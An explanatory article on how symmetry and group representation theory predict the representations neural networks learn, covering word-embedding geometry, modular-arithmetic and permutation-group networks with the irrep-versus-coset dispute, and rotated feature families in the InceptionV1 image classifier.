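# Using symmetry to predict what neural networks learn, beyond arithmetic tasks

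## Symmetry, and why it constrains what a network learns

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves the object unchanged. A square looks the same after a ninety-degree turn, and the cycle of months stays the same if every month moves forward by one. Physicists routinely use symmetries to work out what a system can do before they measure it. Researchers in interpretability, the part of machine learning that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs, would like to know whether they can similarly use a symmetry to predict what a network will contain before looking inside.

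Symmetry can predict what networks learn for one family of small problems. Networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face represent the numbers as points on circles, as the mathematics of the clock predicts. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) traces this pattern through seven earlier studies. Prediction is harder for language and vision models because their symmetries are often approximate or unknown, and may come from the text or photographs in the training data rather than from any task.

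### Groups, actions and irreps

A group is a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each transformation, and the result of doing any two in sequence. The twelve shifts of the calendar, by 0 to 11 months, form a group. A shift by five followed by a shift by nine is a shift by two, and a shift by seven undoes a shift by five. The rotations of an image about its centre also form a group.

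A group action is a rule for how each transformation in a group moves the items of some set. The same group can act on different things. The calendar shifts act on the names of the months, for example by sending March to April, and on any list of twelve numbers attached to the months, by sliding the list along. Rotations act on an image by moving its pixels, and they may act in some other way on a network's activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer).

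A function is invariant if transforming its input leaves its output unchanged, and equivariant if the output changes in a corresponding way, so that f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in the group. For example, whether a photograph contains a cat is invariant under rotation, while the direction of the cat's tail is equivariant because it rotates with the image. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an image classifier in which ten units detect the same curve in ten orientations. When the image is rotated by a tenth of a turn, the activity passes approximately from each unit to the next.

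An irreducible representation, or irrep, is one of the smallest building blocks by which a group can act as matrices. Sliding a list of twelve numbers is multiplication by a twelve-by-twelve matrix, but that matrix comes apart into smaller pieces. A constant list stays put under every shift. Lists that swing up and down once a year fill a plane, spanned by one cosine wave and one sine wave, and a one-month shift rotates that plane by 30 degrees. Waves with two, three, four and five cycles a year fill four more planes, which rotate by 60, 90, 120 and 150 degrees. A list that alternates between plus and minus flips sign. That makes one dimension, five planes and one more dimension, twelve in all, and with real numbers none of the pieces splits further. (With complex numbers each plane splits into two, which changes the bookkeeping and little else.)

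### The shift argument

Suppose a table records how similar each pair of items in a cycle is, and the similarity depends only on how far apart the items are. Bamieh (2018), in *Discovering Transforms*, shows how to derive sine waves from such a table without assuming them at the start.

Each row of the table is the row above it shifted one place around the cycle. Shifting a list of numbers around the cycle and then multiplying it by the table therefore gives the same result as multiplying first and then shifting. If S is the shift matrix and M is the table, the two matrices commute, so SM = MS.

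An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Let v be an eigenvector of the shift, so that Sv = λv. Then S(Mv) = M(Sv) = λ(Mv), so Mv is also an eigenvector of the shift with eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalues of the shift are all different, so Mv must be a multiple of v. Every eigenvector of the shift is therefore also an eigenvector of the table M, whatever numbers M contains.

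Sliding an eigenvector of the shift by one place multiplies each entry by the same number λ. After n slides the list of n entries is back where it started, so λⁿ = 1. The solutions are n complex numbers spaced evenly around a circle, and the entries of each eigenvector step around that circle at a constant rate. Their real and imaginary parts are cosine and sine waves with a whole number of cycles, called the Fourier modes. The similarities affect only the table's eigenvalues, each of which is found by multiplying the first row of the table by the corresponding cosine wave, entry by entry, and adding up the results.

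A language model stores each word as a vector, called its embedding. Simple word-embedding models, of which word2vec is the best known, learn only from a co-occurrence matrix, a table of how much more often two words appear near each other than chance would give. If the inner products of the embeddings are to match this table as closely as possible in a few dimensions, the best choice is to take the table's eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, scale each by the square root of its eigenvalue, and read off each word's coordinates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier result that these simple models do approximately this. If the top two eigenvectors are a cosine and a sine of the same frequency, the words lie on a circle.

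### Four seasons

For example, suppose each season has similarity 1.0 with itself, 0.4 with each of its two neighbours and 0.1 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Spring | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Summer | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Autumn | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The constant list (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.9. The cosine wave (1, 0, −1, 0) and the sine wave (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 1.0 − 0.1 = 0.9. The alternating list (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.3.

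The constant mode gives every season the same coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish them, and subtracting the average vector removes it. The next pair of modes, at 0.9, places winter at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67) after scaling, so the seasons lie in order on a circle. In a third dimension, the alternating mode raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, bending the circle into a saddle.

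If the similarities are swapped, to 0.1 for neighbours and 0.4 for opposites, the table keeps the same symmetry and the same eigenvectors. The eigenvalues become 1.6 for the constant mode, 0.6 twice for the circle and 1.2 for the alternating mode. A one-dimensional embedding would now put winter and summer together at one end and spring and autumn at the other. Symmetry determines which shapes are possible, but which of them come first depends on the similarity values. Anyone who predicts a circle from cyclic symmetry is therefore also assuming that similarity falls off with distance.

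### Groups other than cycles

Shifts of a cycle commute, but many transformations do not. For example, reflecting an equilateral triangle and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it and then reflecting it. Matrices that do not commute cannot all share a full set of eigenvectors, and as Bamieh notes, the best one can do is break them all into the same small blocks. These blocks are the irreps. The triangle has six symmetries and three irreps, two of dimension one and one of dimension two. In the two-dimensional irrep, each symmetry is a 2×2 matrix, and the entries of these matrices replace the sines and cosines used for a cycle.

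Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) proved the general result in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. Suppose a group acts on a family of words so that exactly one transformation carries any given word to any other, and the co-occurrence table M is invariant, meaning that M(g·x, g·y) = M(x, y) for every g. Then the leading coordinates of the word embeddings are entries of irrep matrices, each scaled by a factor that depends on the table. For the cycle, this recovers the Fourier modes of Karkada and colleagues. The proof extends to continuous groups and to spaces such as the surface of a sphere, where the blocks have dimensions 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on.

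The theorem also implies that all the directions within a block share an eigenvalue, which is why 0.9 appeared twice for the seasons. Before plotting anything, a researcher who suspects a particular symmetry group can check whether the eigenvalues repeat the expected number of times.

### Symmetry of the task, symmetry of the data

The symmetry so far has been in a table of statistics, whereas the older results on clock addition start from a symmetry of the task.

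A task symmetry is a transformation of the inputs that changes the correct answer in a known way or leaves it the same. In clock-face addition, for example, adding one to either number adds one to the answer. A statistical symmetry is a transformation that leaves the statistics of the training data approximately unchanged. For example, replacing every month in a large body of text with the next month would hardly change how often each pair of months appears together. This symmetry is present in the text even if the model is never given a task involving months.

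The symmetry a network learns can come entirely from the answers or entirely from which inputs occur together. Suppose a network learns clock addition from a list in which every pair of numbers appears once. Every pair is equally frequent, so the circular arrangement of the numbers has to come from the answers. In ordinary text, by contrast, the pattern is in which words occur together, and there may be no question to answer.

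*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (2023) sorts the symmetries built into a model into three types, based on whether the transformed inputs occur in the data and whether the right answers transform accordingly. If both hold, the equivariance is correct. If the transformed inputs occur but the right answers don't transform accordingly, it is incorrect. For example, rotating a handwritten 6 by half a turn produces a 9, which needs a different label. If the transformed inputs never occur, as with upside-down cats in most photograph collections, the equivariance is extrinsic, and the data can't be used to confirm or refute the symmetry.

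For symmetries of the task, *Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) proves that in certain kinds of network, including single fully connected layers, invariance to a finite group forces the weights to match irreps of that group up to a linear transformation. If the network is only nearly invariant, within stated bounds, and its weights are nearly orthonormal, the group's whole multiplication table can still be recovered from the weights. But these results assume a network that is already invariant or nearly so, and training may never get it there. *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data* (2024) trained three standard kinds of image network on handwritten digits, with some digits present in every rotation and others in only some. The networks failed to carry the symmetry over to the digits with missing rotations.

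The weak point of the statistical argument is instead its premise of invariance. For simple word embeddings, the geometry is derived from the table, which leaves little room for error. But Storan and colleagues concede that many word families will have no such invariance. They also concede that applying their theorems to the activations of large language models rests on an empirical premise, since the proofs concern only word embeddings.

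### Arrangement and computation

The predictions above are representation predictions, which describe how items are arranged in a network's activations. A mechanism prediction describes the steps by which the network computes its answer from that arrangement. The two are easy to confuse because a circle of twelve months looks so much like a device for adding months.

Finding that a network places numbers on a circle, as on a clock face, does not show how it adds them, even in principle. It could add the angles of the two numbers, or it could take the midpoint of their two points and work out which "slice" of the disc the midpoint falls in. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that small networks with different architectures used one method or the other. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) disputes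 this and finds that both architectures implement the same algorithm. Both sides agreed that the embeddings were circular, so they had to look at later stages of the computation to argue their case.

Llama-3.1-8B, an open large language model from Meta, is a starker example. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how it answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months on a circle, but it finds the answer by ordinary addition. It computes 6 + 8 = 14 using waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, then converts 14 to February. Someone who saw the circle and inferred that the model rotates by twelfths of a turn would therefore have been wrong about how it computes the answer.

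Most of the models discussed here are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position, a transformer keeps a running vector, the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of these vectors varies most, in decreasing order. Plots that show the months arranged in a circle are usually made with PCA. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some quantity from the activations.

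Both are evidence about arrangement, but probes need particular care. The residual stream has thousands of dimensions, so a linear probe can fit twelve points to almost any target, including a circle. To limit this, Feucht and colleagues searched for circles only within the top five principal components. A probe may also read out information that the network never uses.

The standard evidence for a mechanism is a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes part of the activations and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesis predicts. For example, suppose a model correctly answers "autumn" when asked which season comes two after spring. The researcher then replaces only the part of its activations thought to encode "spring" with the corresponding part from a prompt about summer. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should become "winter".

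### How approximate is approximate?

No real table is exactly symmetric, so Storan and colleagues measure how close a table is to symmetric. They replace each entry with the average of all the entries that the symmetry would make equal, which gives the group-averaged table. They then calculate the share of the variance among the original entries that this table explains. A score of 1 means exact symmetry. They report a score of 0.87 for the months in Wikipedia text.

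A small change to the seasons example shows what such a score does and doesn't establish. If winter–spring and summer–autumn have similarity 0.45, and spring–summer and autumn–winter have 0.35, averaging restores 0.4 for all four pairs, and the averaged table explains 0.99 of the variance. The two eigenvalues that were equal become 1.0 and 0.8. The seasons stay on a ring in the right order, but the gaps between them alternate between 84 and 96 degrees rather than all being 90. The prediction is therefore only slightly worse when the symmetry is slightly off, which is what makes the method usable on real data.

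But a wrong arrangement scores almost as well as 0.99. With the seasons out of order, so that winter is opposite spring, the averaged table still explains 0.93 of the variance. This is because most of the variance, 0.85, comes from the contrast between the 1.0s on the diagonal and everything else. A high score therefore needs a baseline for comparison. One way to get one, which Storan and colleagues apply to musical chords, is to shuffle the labels many times and count how often a random arrangement scores as well as the proposed one.

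*To Augment or Not to Augment?* (2025) offers another measure of symmetry for images, where there is no table to average. The method splits the dataset in two, applies a random transformation from the group to every item in one half, and trains a classifier to tell the halves apart. If the data already had the symmetry, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy on new examples stays near one half. A weak classifier would also score near one half on data with no symmetry, so the measure depends on how good the classifier is.

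## Networks trained on group operations

Symmetry has worked best as a guide to what neural networks learn when the task is modular addition, also called clock addition. The symmetry of this task is exact, so it does not have to be estimated. To add two numbers this way, divide their sum by a fixed number (the modulus) and keep the remainder. For example, 3 + 6 = 2 modulo 7.

### Adding by rotating

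Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 113. Each input was two number tokens and an equals sign, and the network had to pick one of 113 answers. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those but got most of the others wrong. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, it started getting nearly all of them right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Memorised answers couldn't explain the network's accuracy on pairs it hadn't seen, so the team examined its weights to find out how it was adding.

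They found an algorithm built from the Fourier modes of the 113-hour clock. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The network then does the following:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. The middle layers multiply these together to get the angle of the sum, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
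3. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which equals cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). The score peaks at 1 when c is the right answer.
4. The network does this at several frequencies and adds up the scores.

For example, when adding 3 + 6 modulo 7 at frequency 1, 3 has cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 has cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The identities in step 2 give −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 2. Step 3 then compares that point with all seven candidate answers.

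| Candidate c | Frequency 1 only | Frequencies 1 and 2 | Frequencies 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.62 | 0.40 | −0.50 |
| 0 and 4 | −0.22 | −1.12 | −0.50 |
| 5 and 6 | −0.90 | −0.28 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to get the right answer, but only by a narrow margin. Modulo 113, the runner-up would score 0.998 against 1 for the right answer. Extra frequencies widen the margin because each gives high scores to different wrong answers. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five of the 56 available frequencies. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved that the number of random frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The frequency counts in their trained networks grew at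 about that rate.

Evidence supports every step of the algorithm. The embedding had sizeable components at only six frequencies, and the later layers relied mainly on five of them. The matrix that turns hidden neurons into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five. Nanda and colleagues projected the neurons' activations onto those directions and got multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which explained over 90% of the variance. Deleting the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while deleting all the others slightly improved it. Replacing the network's scores with the fitted formula also lowered the error, so the parts of the scores that the formula omitted weren't helping.

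*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in a quite different kind of network, an image-generating diffusion model that learned to add numbers presented as pictures.

Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime is equivalent to adding on a clock. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so every number except zero is a power of 3, and multiplying two of them means adding their exponents on a six-hour clock. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 = 3⁵ = 5. When researchers first looked for waves in the embeddings of networks trained to multiply, they found a mix of every frequency, which suggested a different and less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) looked for waves in the exponents instead and found a few clean frequencies. The group was already well known,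 but the earlier analysis had made the wrong assumption about how it acts on the tokens, which made orderly weights look disorderly.

### From waves to matrices

The sines and cosines used in clock arithmetic are entries in the matrices of the cyclic group's irreducible representations (irreps), which suggests a method for any finite group. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes one. An irrep ρ assigns each group element g a matrix ρ(g), with ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The proposed network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b) in its embeddings, multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each candidate answer c by the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. Among the matrices of an irrep, the identity matrix has the largest trace, and ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) is the identity when c = ab.

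For a clock, the matrices are rotations of the plane and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the earlier score. For the six symmetries of a triangle, the two-dimensional irrep gives the identity a trace of 2, the two rotations −1 and the three reflections 0, so the correct answer scores 2 and the others score −1 or 0. Some irreps can't identify the answer alone. For example, the "sign" irrep of a permutation group assigns 1 to half of the permutations and −1 to the other half, so it can only narrow the answer down to one half.

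Chughtai and colleagues tested the recipe on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, all permutations of five objects and of six objects, and the even permutations of five objects. They trained two architectures on each, with four random starting points per group.

The network studied most closely was trained on S5, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects. Its embeddings used only 17 of the 120 available dimensions, one for the sign irreducible representation (irrep) and 16 for the entries of the four-by-four standard irrep. The traces of those two irreps explained 85% of the variance in the network's scores, and discarding the other 15% did no harm. Deleting the standard irrep's ρ(ab), the matrix for the product of inputs a and b, from the hidden layer raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, well above the 4.8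 of random guessing.

The evidence was weakest for the middle step, in which the network multiplies ρ(a) and ρ(b) to get ρ(ab). In the neurons devoted to the standard irrep, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance. ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately accounted for most of the rest, and 12% was unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the network relied on the ρ(ab) part, but did not explain in detail how a layer of simple neurons could multiply two four-by-four matrices.

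The symmetry also did not determine which irreps a network would use. In 50 training runs on S5 that differed only in their random start, most networks learned two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some learned more or different ones. The researchers had guessed that networks would prefer low-dimensional irreps, but this was only loosely true. For instance, S5 has two four-dimensional irreps, and the networks learned one much more often than the other.

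### The coset dispute

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the permutation experiments with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion about the algorithm the network learned.

Their account uses subgroups, which are smaller groups inside the group. A subgroup divides the whole group into equal-sized blocks called cosets. For example, each permutation of five elements is a way to rearrange five people in five numbered seats. The 24 permutations that keep the person in seat 5 there form a subgroup. Sorting all 120 permutations by where they send that person gives five blocks of 24, which are the subgroup's cosets.

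Suppose the network has to combine two shuffles. One neuron that Stander and colleagues describe adds two numbers. The first shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on whether it moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The second contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on whether the person it moves to seat 1 comes from seat 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The numbers add to zero exactly when these two seats match, which means that the combined shuffle moves the person in seat 5 to seat 1. The neuron passes on positive totals and turns negative ones into zero, so whenever it is active, the combined shuffle does not move that person to seat 1. The network uses 25 such tests, one for each pair of seats, to identify the combined shuffle, and it never multiplies matrices.

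The observational evidence for this was strong. Across 128 networks trained on S5 and 100 trained on S6, over 99% of neurons had inputs that varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than across the whole group, and most of these inputs barely varied within cosets. In 126 of the 128 S5 networks, removing the neurons that didn't fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged. Stander and colleagues also flipped the sign of one permutation's contribution, which reduced accuracy to zero, while flipping both left it at 100%, as expected if the two contributions cancel. When they made the neurons output the absolute value of the total, the loss went down. That makes sense if the neurons are testing for zero, but the irrep algorithm gives no reason to expect it.

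| Observation | Irrep account | Coset account |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings use only a few irreps | Predicted | Follows for the subgroups in question |
| Scores track the traces of those irreps | Predicted | Follows from counting shared cosets |
| Each neuron draws on a single irrep | Fits | Partly explained |
| Neuron inputs are constant on cosets | Not predicted | Predicted |
| Ignoring the sign of a neuron's total lowers the loss | Not predicted | Predicted |

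The two teams disagreed about whether the networks multiply matrices. Chughtai and colleagues extracted the product matrices from the hidden layer almost perfectly. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the sign irrep, whose matrices are single numbers.

### Reconciling the two accounts

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure in the same kind of network that both earlier teams had missed. The standard irrep ρ of S5 acts on a four-dimensional space containing five evenly spaced vectors, which its matrices permute just as S5 permutes five objects. A neuron's input for a group element g is the inner product of a fixed vector a with ρ(g)b, where b is one of these five vectors.

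Both earlier descriptions are therefore true of an individual neuron's input. The input is a combination of entries of ρ(g), so it belongs to a single irrep. It is also the same for every g that sends b to the same place, so it is constant on cosets. Wu and colleagues also proved the converse, that any function with both properties must have this form.

They then worked out how the neurons fit together, which neither earlier account had explained. A complete circuit has a neuron for every pair of vectors in the set, all sharing the same a. This also solves the puzzle of the two four-dimensional irreps. The smallest set of vectors that the standard irrep can shuffle has five members, so its circuit needs 25 neurons. For the other irrep, the smallest set has ten, so its circuit needs 100. Ranking the irreps by the number of neurons required, rather than by dimension, matches how often networks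 learn them.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that reads a network's weights and returns a guaranteed minimum accuracy, in about a third of the time it takes to try every input. The guarantee is higher when the explanation fits the weights more closely. Of 100 networks trained on S5, 45 got a guarantee of at least 95%, but roughly half got a guarantee of zero. In many of those failures, the weights visibly differed from the proposed circuit, for example by leaving out some of the pairs. A similar program based on the coset account gave a guarantee of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues caution that a poor guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, since they may have translated it into a program badly.

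They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. An intervention can therefore turn out as a hypothesis predicts even when the hypothesis is wrong, so passing such a test is weaker support than it looks.

McCracken and colleagues later extended the coset idea to clock addition by using "approximate cosets". Exact cosets don't work on the 113-hour clock because 113 is prime, so the clock has no subgroups to divide it into smaller blocks. On a 66-hour clock, a wave-shaped neuron of frequency 11 peaks at every sixth number, and these numbers form an exact coset. On a 67-hour clock, the peaks don't line up with the numbers, but the neuron is still active on a set of numbers that behave alike, which is an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a rough block, and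 the blocks for several frequencies overlap in one number, much as the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 together determine the hour on an ordinary clock.

McCracken and colleagues argue that this one algorithm covers all the earlier readings of modular addition, including the clock and pizza methods, and they found it in networks of up to four layers. But they say it is abstract enough that quite different low-level computations can carry it out. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" therefore depends partly on how finely one describes them. In *Can Small Transformers Learn the Language of Coxeter Groups?*, Grigsby, Lin and colleagues (2026) still cite the irrep and coset accounts as an example of experts disagreeing about what a network has learned.

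The researchers in this dispute all knew the exact group, and the teams studying S5 used the same task and architecture. They could use symmetry to predict that the networks would learn the group's irreducible representations, but not how the hidden layer would combine them. Three papers have worked on that question, and it remains unresolved for about half of the S5 networks.

### When training provably finds irreps

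The results above describe networks after training. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study why training produces irreps, and prove that it must do so under certain assumptions.

Their network has one hidden layer. Each neuron looks up one number for the left element and one for the right, adds them and squares the total. The square (x + y)² contains the term 2xy, and the network needs such products for the trigonometric identities. By the theorem, each neuron's weights converge from a random start, with probability one, to a single irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different), and all other components decay. The remaining weights have the form a·ρ(g)b, which Wu and colleagues also found in trained networks, although the theorem doesn't require b to belong to a set that the matrices permute.

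For groups in which order doesn't matter, such as clock arithmetic, He and colleagues also prove that the neurons spread evenly over all the irreps and that a wide enough network gets every answer right. Up to scale and a constant, the correct answer scores 2, while doubling either input gives a "ghost" answer that scores 1. For 3 + 6 modulo 7, the correct answer is 2, and the ghosts are 6 (3 + 3) and 5 (6 + 6). The ghosts come from the x² and y² terms. For groups in which order matters, they observe perfect accuracy in experiments but do not prove it.

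The assumptions are fairly strong:

- The network trains on the complete table of inputs. There are no unseen pairs, so the theorem doesn't explain the generalisation that Nanda and colleagues observed.
- The neurons square their inputs, whereas the networks in the coset dispute used the more common rule of setting negative totals to zero.
- The network's scores stay close to zero while the irreps form, which lets He and colleagues replace the true loss with a simpler one. They show that training on the two losses stays close for any fixed length of time, but the convergence result is about the simpler loss in the limit of infinite time.
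- Training has two stages. The first changes only the directions of the weights, and the second freezes those and adjusts only their overall size.

The group doesn't determine which irreps a network learns. By one argument in the paper, small irreps should have the advantage, because they can reach a higher value of the quantity that training maximises. But in experiments on the permutations of four objects, networks learned larger irreps more often, apparently because random initialisation gives those irreps a bigger share of the weights. Chughtai and colleagues saw something closer to the reverse on S5, where none of their 50 networks learned the six-dimensional irrep. The two set-ups differ in several ways, so the results don't conflict, but nobody could have predicted either from the group alone.

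### Multiplication without inverses

The irrep algorithm scores a candidate c using its inverse, which every element of a group has. Under multiplication modulo a number that isn't prime, some nonzero numbers have no inverse. For example, 4 × 3 and 14 × 3 both equal 12 modulo 15, so no number can undo multiplication by 3.

Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a one-layer transformer on multiplication modulo 165, which is 3 × 5 × 11. Some numbers have no inverse modulo 165, but every number has a local inverse within the class of numbers that have the same greatest common divisor with 165. Modulo 15, for example, the numbers whose greatest common divisor with 15 is 3 are 3, 6, 9 and 12. These form a group with 6 as the identity, since multiplying any of them by 6 leaves it unchanged, and 3 is the local inverse of 12 because 12 × 3 = 6. Modulo 165 there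 are eight such classes. Chen and colleagues propose that the network first works out which class the product falls in, then runs the irrep algorithm inside that class with local inverses.

The embeddings fit this well. In the class of numbers with ordinary inverses, eight of 79 frequencies accounted for 97% of the variation, and the figures for four other classes were between 94% and 99%. One attention head followed the boundaries between classes, while the other three showed finer patterns within them. The fit to the network's final scores was more uneven, ranging from 71% to 99% of the variance. The lowest figure was for the numbers with ordinary inverses, which is surprising because they form a true group, so the original algorithm should apply to them unchanged. Chen and colleagues suspect that additional mechanisms are involved there. They also stress that all their evidence is correlational,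 which is a serious limitation given the coset dispute. Their method covers only moduli not divisible by any perfect square other than 1, since other moduli have classes without local inverses.

### What made prediction easy

Symmetry did well as a guide to representations in these experiments, and they had several advantages that other settings lack.

- The researchers knew the group exactly, because they had chosen it. Multiplication modulo a prime still looked disorderly until someone used the right action.
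- Each network had one task, so nothing else competed for its weights. A pretrained language model also has periodic features for numbers, but it uses the same activations for much else besides.
- Each token always stood for the same group element, so the embedding could store that element's irrep matrix once and for all. This fails when symbols change meaning from one prompt to the next. And each problem combined only two elements, where tracking a long sequence of permutations requires many steps.
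- The researchers could list every possible input. There are 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, for example, and 14,400 for S5. They could therefore take exact Fourier transforms and count every error. Stander and colleagues name this first among the advantages they had over anyone studying a real-world model, and they still found the work difficult.

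## Rotated, mirrored and recoloured features in an image classifier

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 and trained on more than a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. Nobody chose a symmetry for it in advance, whereas in the group tasks researchers chose one and then looked for its effects. Olah and colleagues examined InceptionV1's neurons by hand and found that many are transformed copies of one another. Researchers had often noticed such copies in the first layer of image networks, where the weights are easy to view as small pictures. Their 2020 study also described copies in deeper layers and in the connections between layers.

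InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so each neuron applies the same small grid of weights at every position in the image. The network therefore doesn't need separate neurons to detect the same curve in different places. The design doesn't share weights across rotations, reflections or colours, so the network has to learn any rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies of a neuron during training.

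### Families of features

The ten curve detectors mentioned earlier, which respond in turn as an image rotates, are the best-known family of features related by a transformation. Other families come from other transformations, such as mirroring or recolouring, and some rotational families repeat after less than a full turn.

| Feature | What relates the copies | When the family repeats |
|---|---|---|
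| Curves | Rotation | After 360 degrees |
| Lines | Rotation | After 180 degrees |
| Hatched textures | Rotation | After 90 degrees |
| A spot of one colour surrounded by its opposite | Change of hue | After a full trip round the colour wheel |
| One colour beside its opposite | Rotation and change of hue | After 180 degrees of both together |
| Dog snouts | Left–right reflection | After two reflections |
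| Circles | Change of size | Never |

Lines repeat after 180 degrees because a line turned upside down is the same line. Colour-contrast detectors repeat in a less obvious way. A detector for green on the left and purple on the right becomes one for purple on the left and green on the right if it is rotated by 180 degrees, or if both colours move 180 degrees round the colour wheel. Eight hues and eight orientations would therefore give 32 different detectors instead of 64. Predicting this family requires knowing both that hue and orientation vary and how the two transformations interact.

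### Symmetry in the weights

If two layers both contain rotated families, symmetry also restricts the weights between them. Let W(a → b) be the weights from neuron a to neuron b in a later layer, and let T be a rotation. Then W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)), except that the grid of weights is also rotated. Apart from that rotation, the weights depend only on the relative orientation of the two neurons. Ten curve detectors feeding ten more have 100 connections, but a researcher would need to understand only ten of them if the symmetry were exact.

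Olah and colleagues found approximately this pattern in several circuits (groups of connected neurons). Some of these circuits build orientation-sensitive neurons from neurons that favour no orientation. For example, "high–low frequency" detectors respond to a boundary between fine and smooth texture. They take input from two groups of neurons in the previous layer, one for fine texture and one for smooth. Each detector has positive weights from the fine-texture group on one side of its grid of weights and from the smooth group on the other. Rotating that pattern gives the next detector in the family.

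Other circuits turn oriented features into rotation-invariant ones. Detectors for green–purple borders at different orientations feed a neuron that responds to a spot of one colour surrounded by the other. Each border detector responds to the part of the spot's edge that matches its orientation. When the image rotates, activity moves from one border detector to the next, but the total stays about the same, so the spot detector's response does too. The weights follow the same pattern as in the high–low circuit, with inputs and outputs swapped.

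When both layers contain oriented neurons, the weights between them depend on relative orientation. In the study's example, each of two layers has four curve detectors, spaced 90 degrees apart. Each later detector has positive weights from the earlier detector with the same orientation and negative weights from the one with the opposite orientation. The table of connections has the same shifted rows as the table of seasons, but each entry is a small grid of weights that also rotates.

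This is stronger evidence than a plot of activations, because the weights are part of the computation itself. But the symmetry only predicts which weights should match. The researchers had to look at the weights to learn that matching curves excite each other and opposite curves inhibit each other. They also say they picked these neurons for their clean weights and even spacing, so the typical connection is probably messier.

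### A network with the copies forced in

As a check, Olah and colleagues trained a second network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, on ImageNet. They forced half of its neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. In the one layer they examined, they found counterparts of several natural families: curve detectors, object-boundary detectors, detectors for sharp bumps in an outline, and detectors for fur parting in a particular direction.

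They count this as a successful prediction, and it is some evidence that they hadn't imagined the families. If the curve detectors had been an accident of one training run, we would have little reason to expect them in a network with a different design. But the design guaranteed 16 copies of every feature in the first half of the network, so training only determined what the features were. The result supports describing the natural families as one template plus its rotations, but it can't show that an unconstrained network will form such families.

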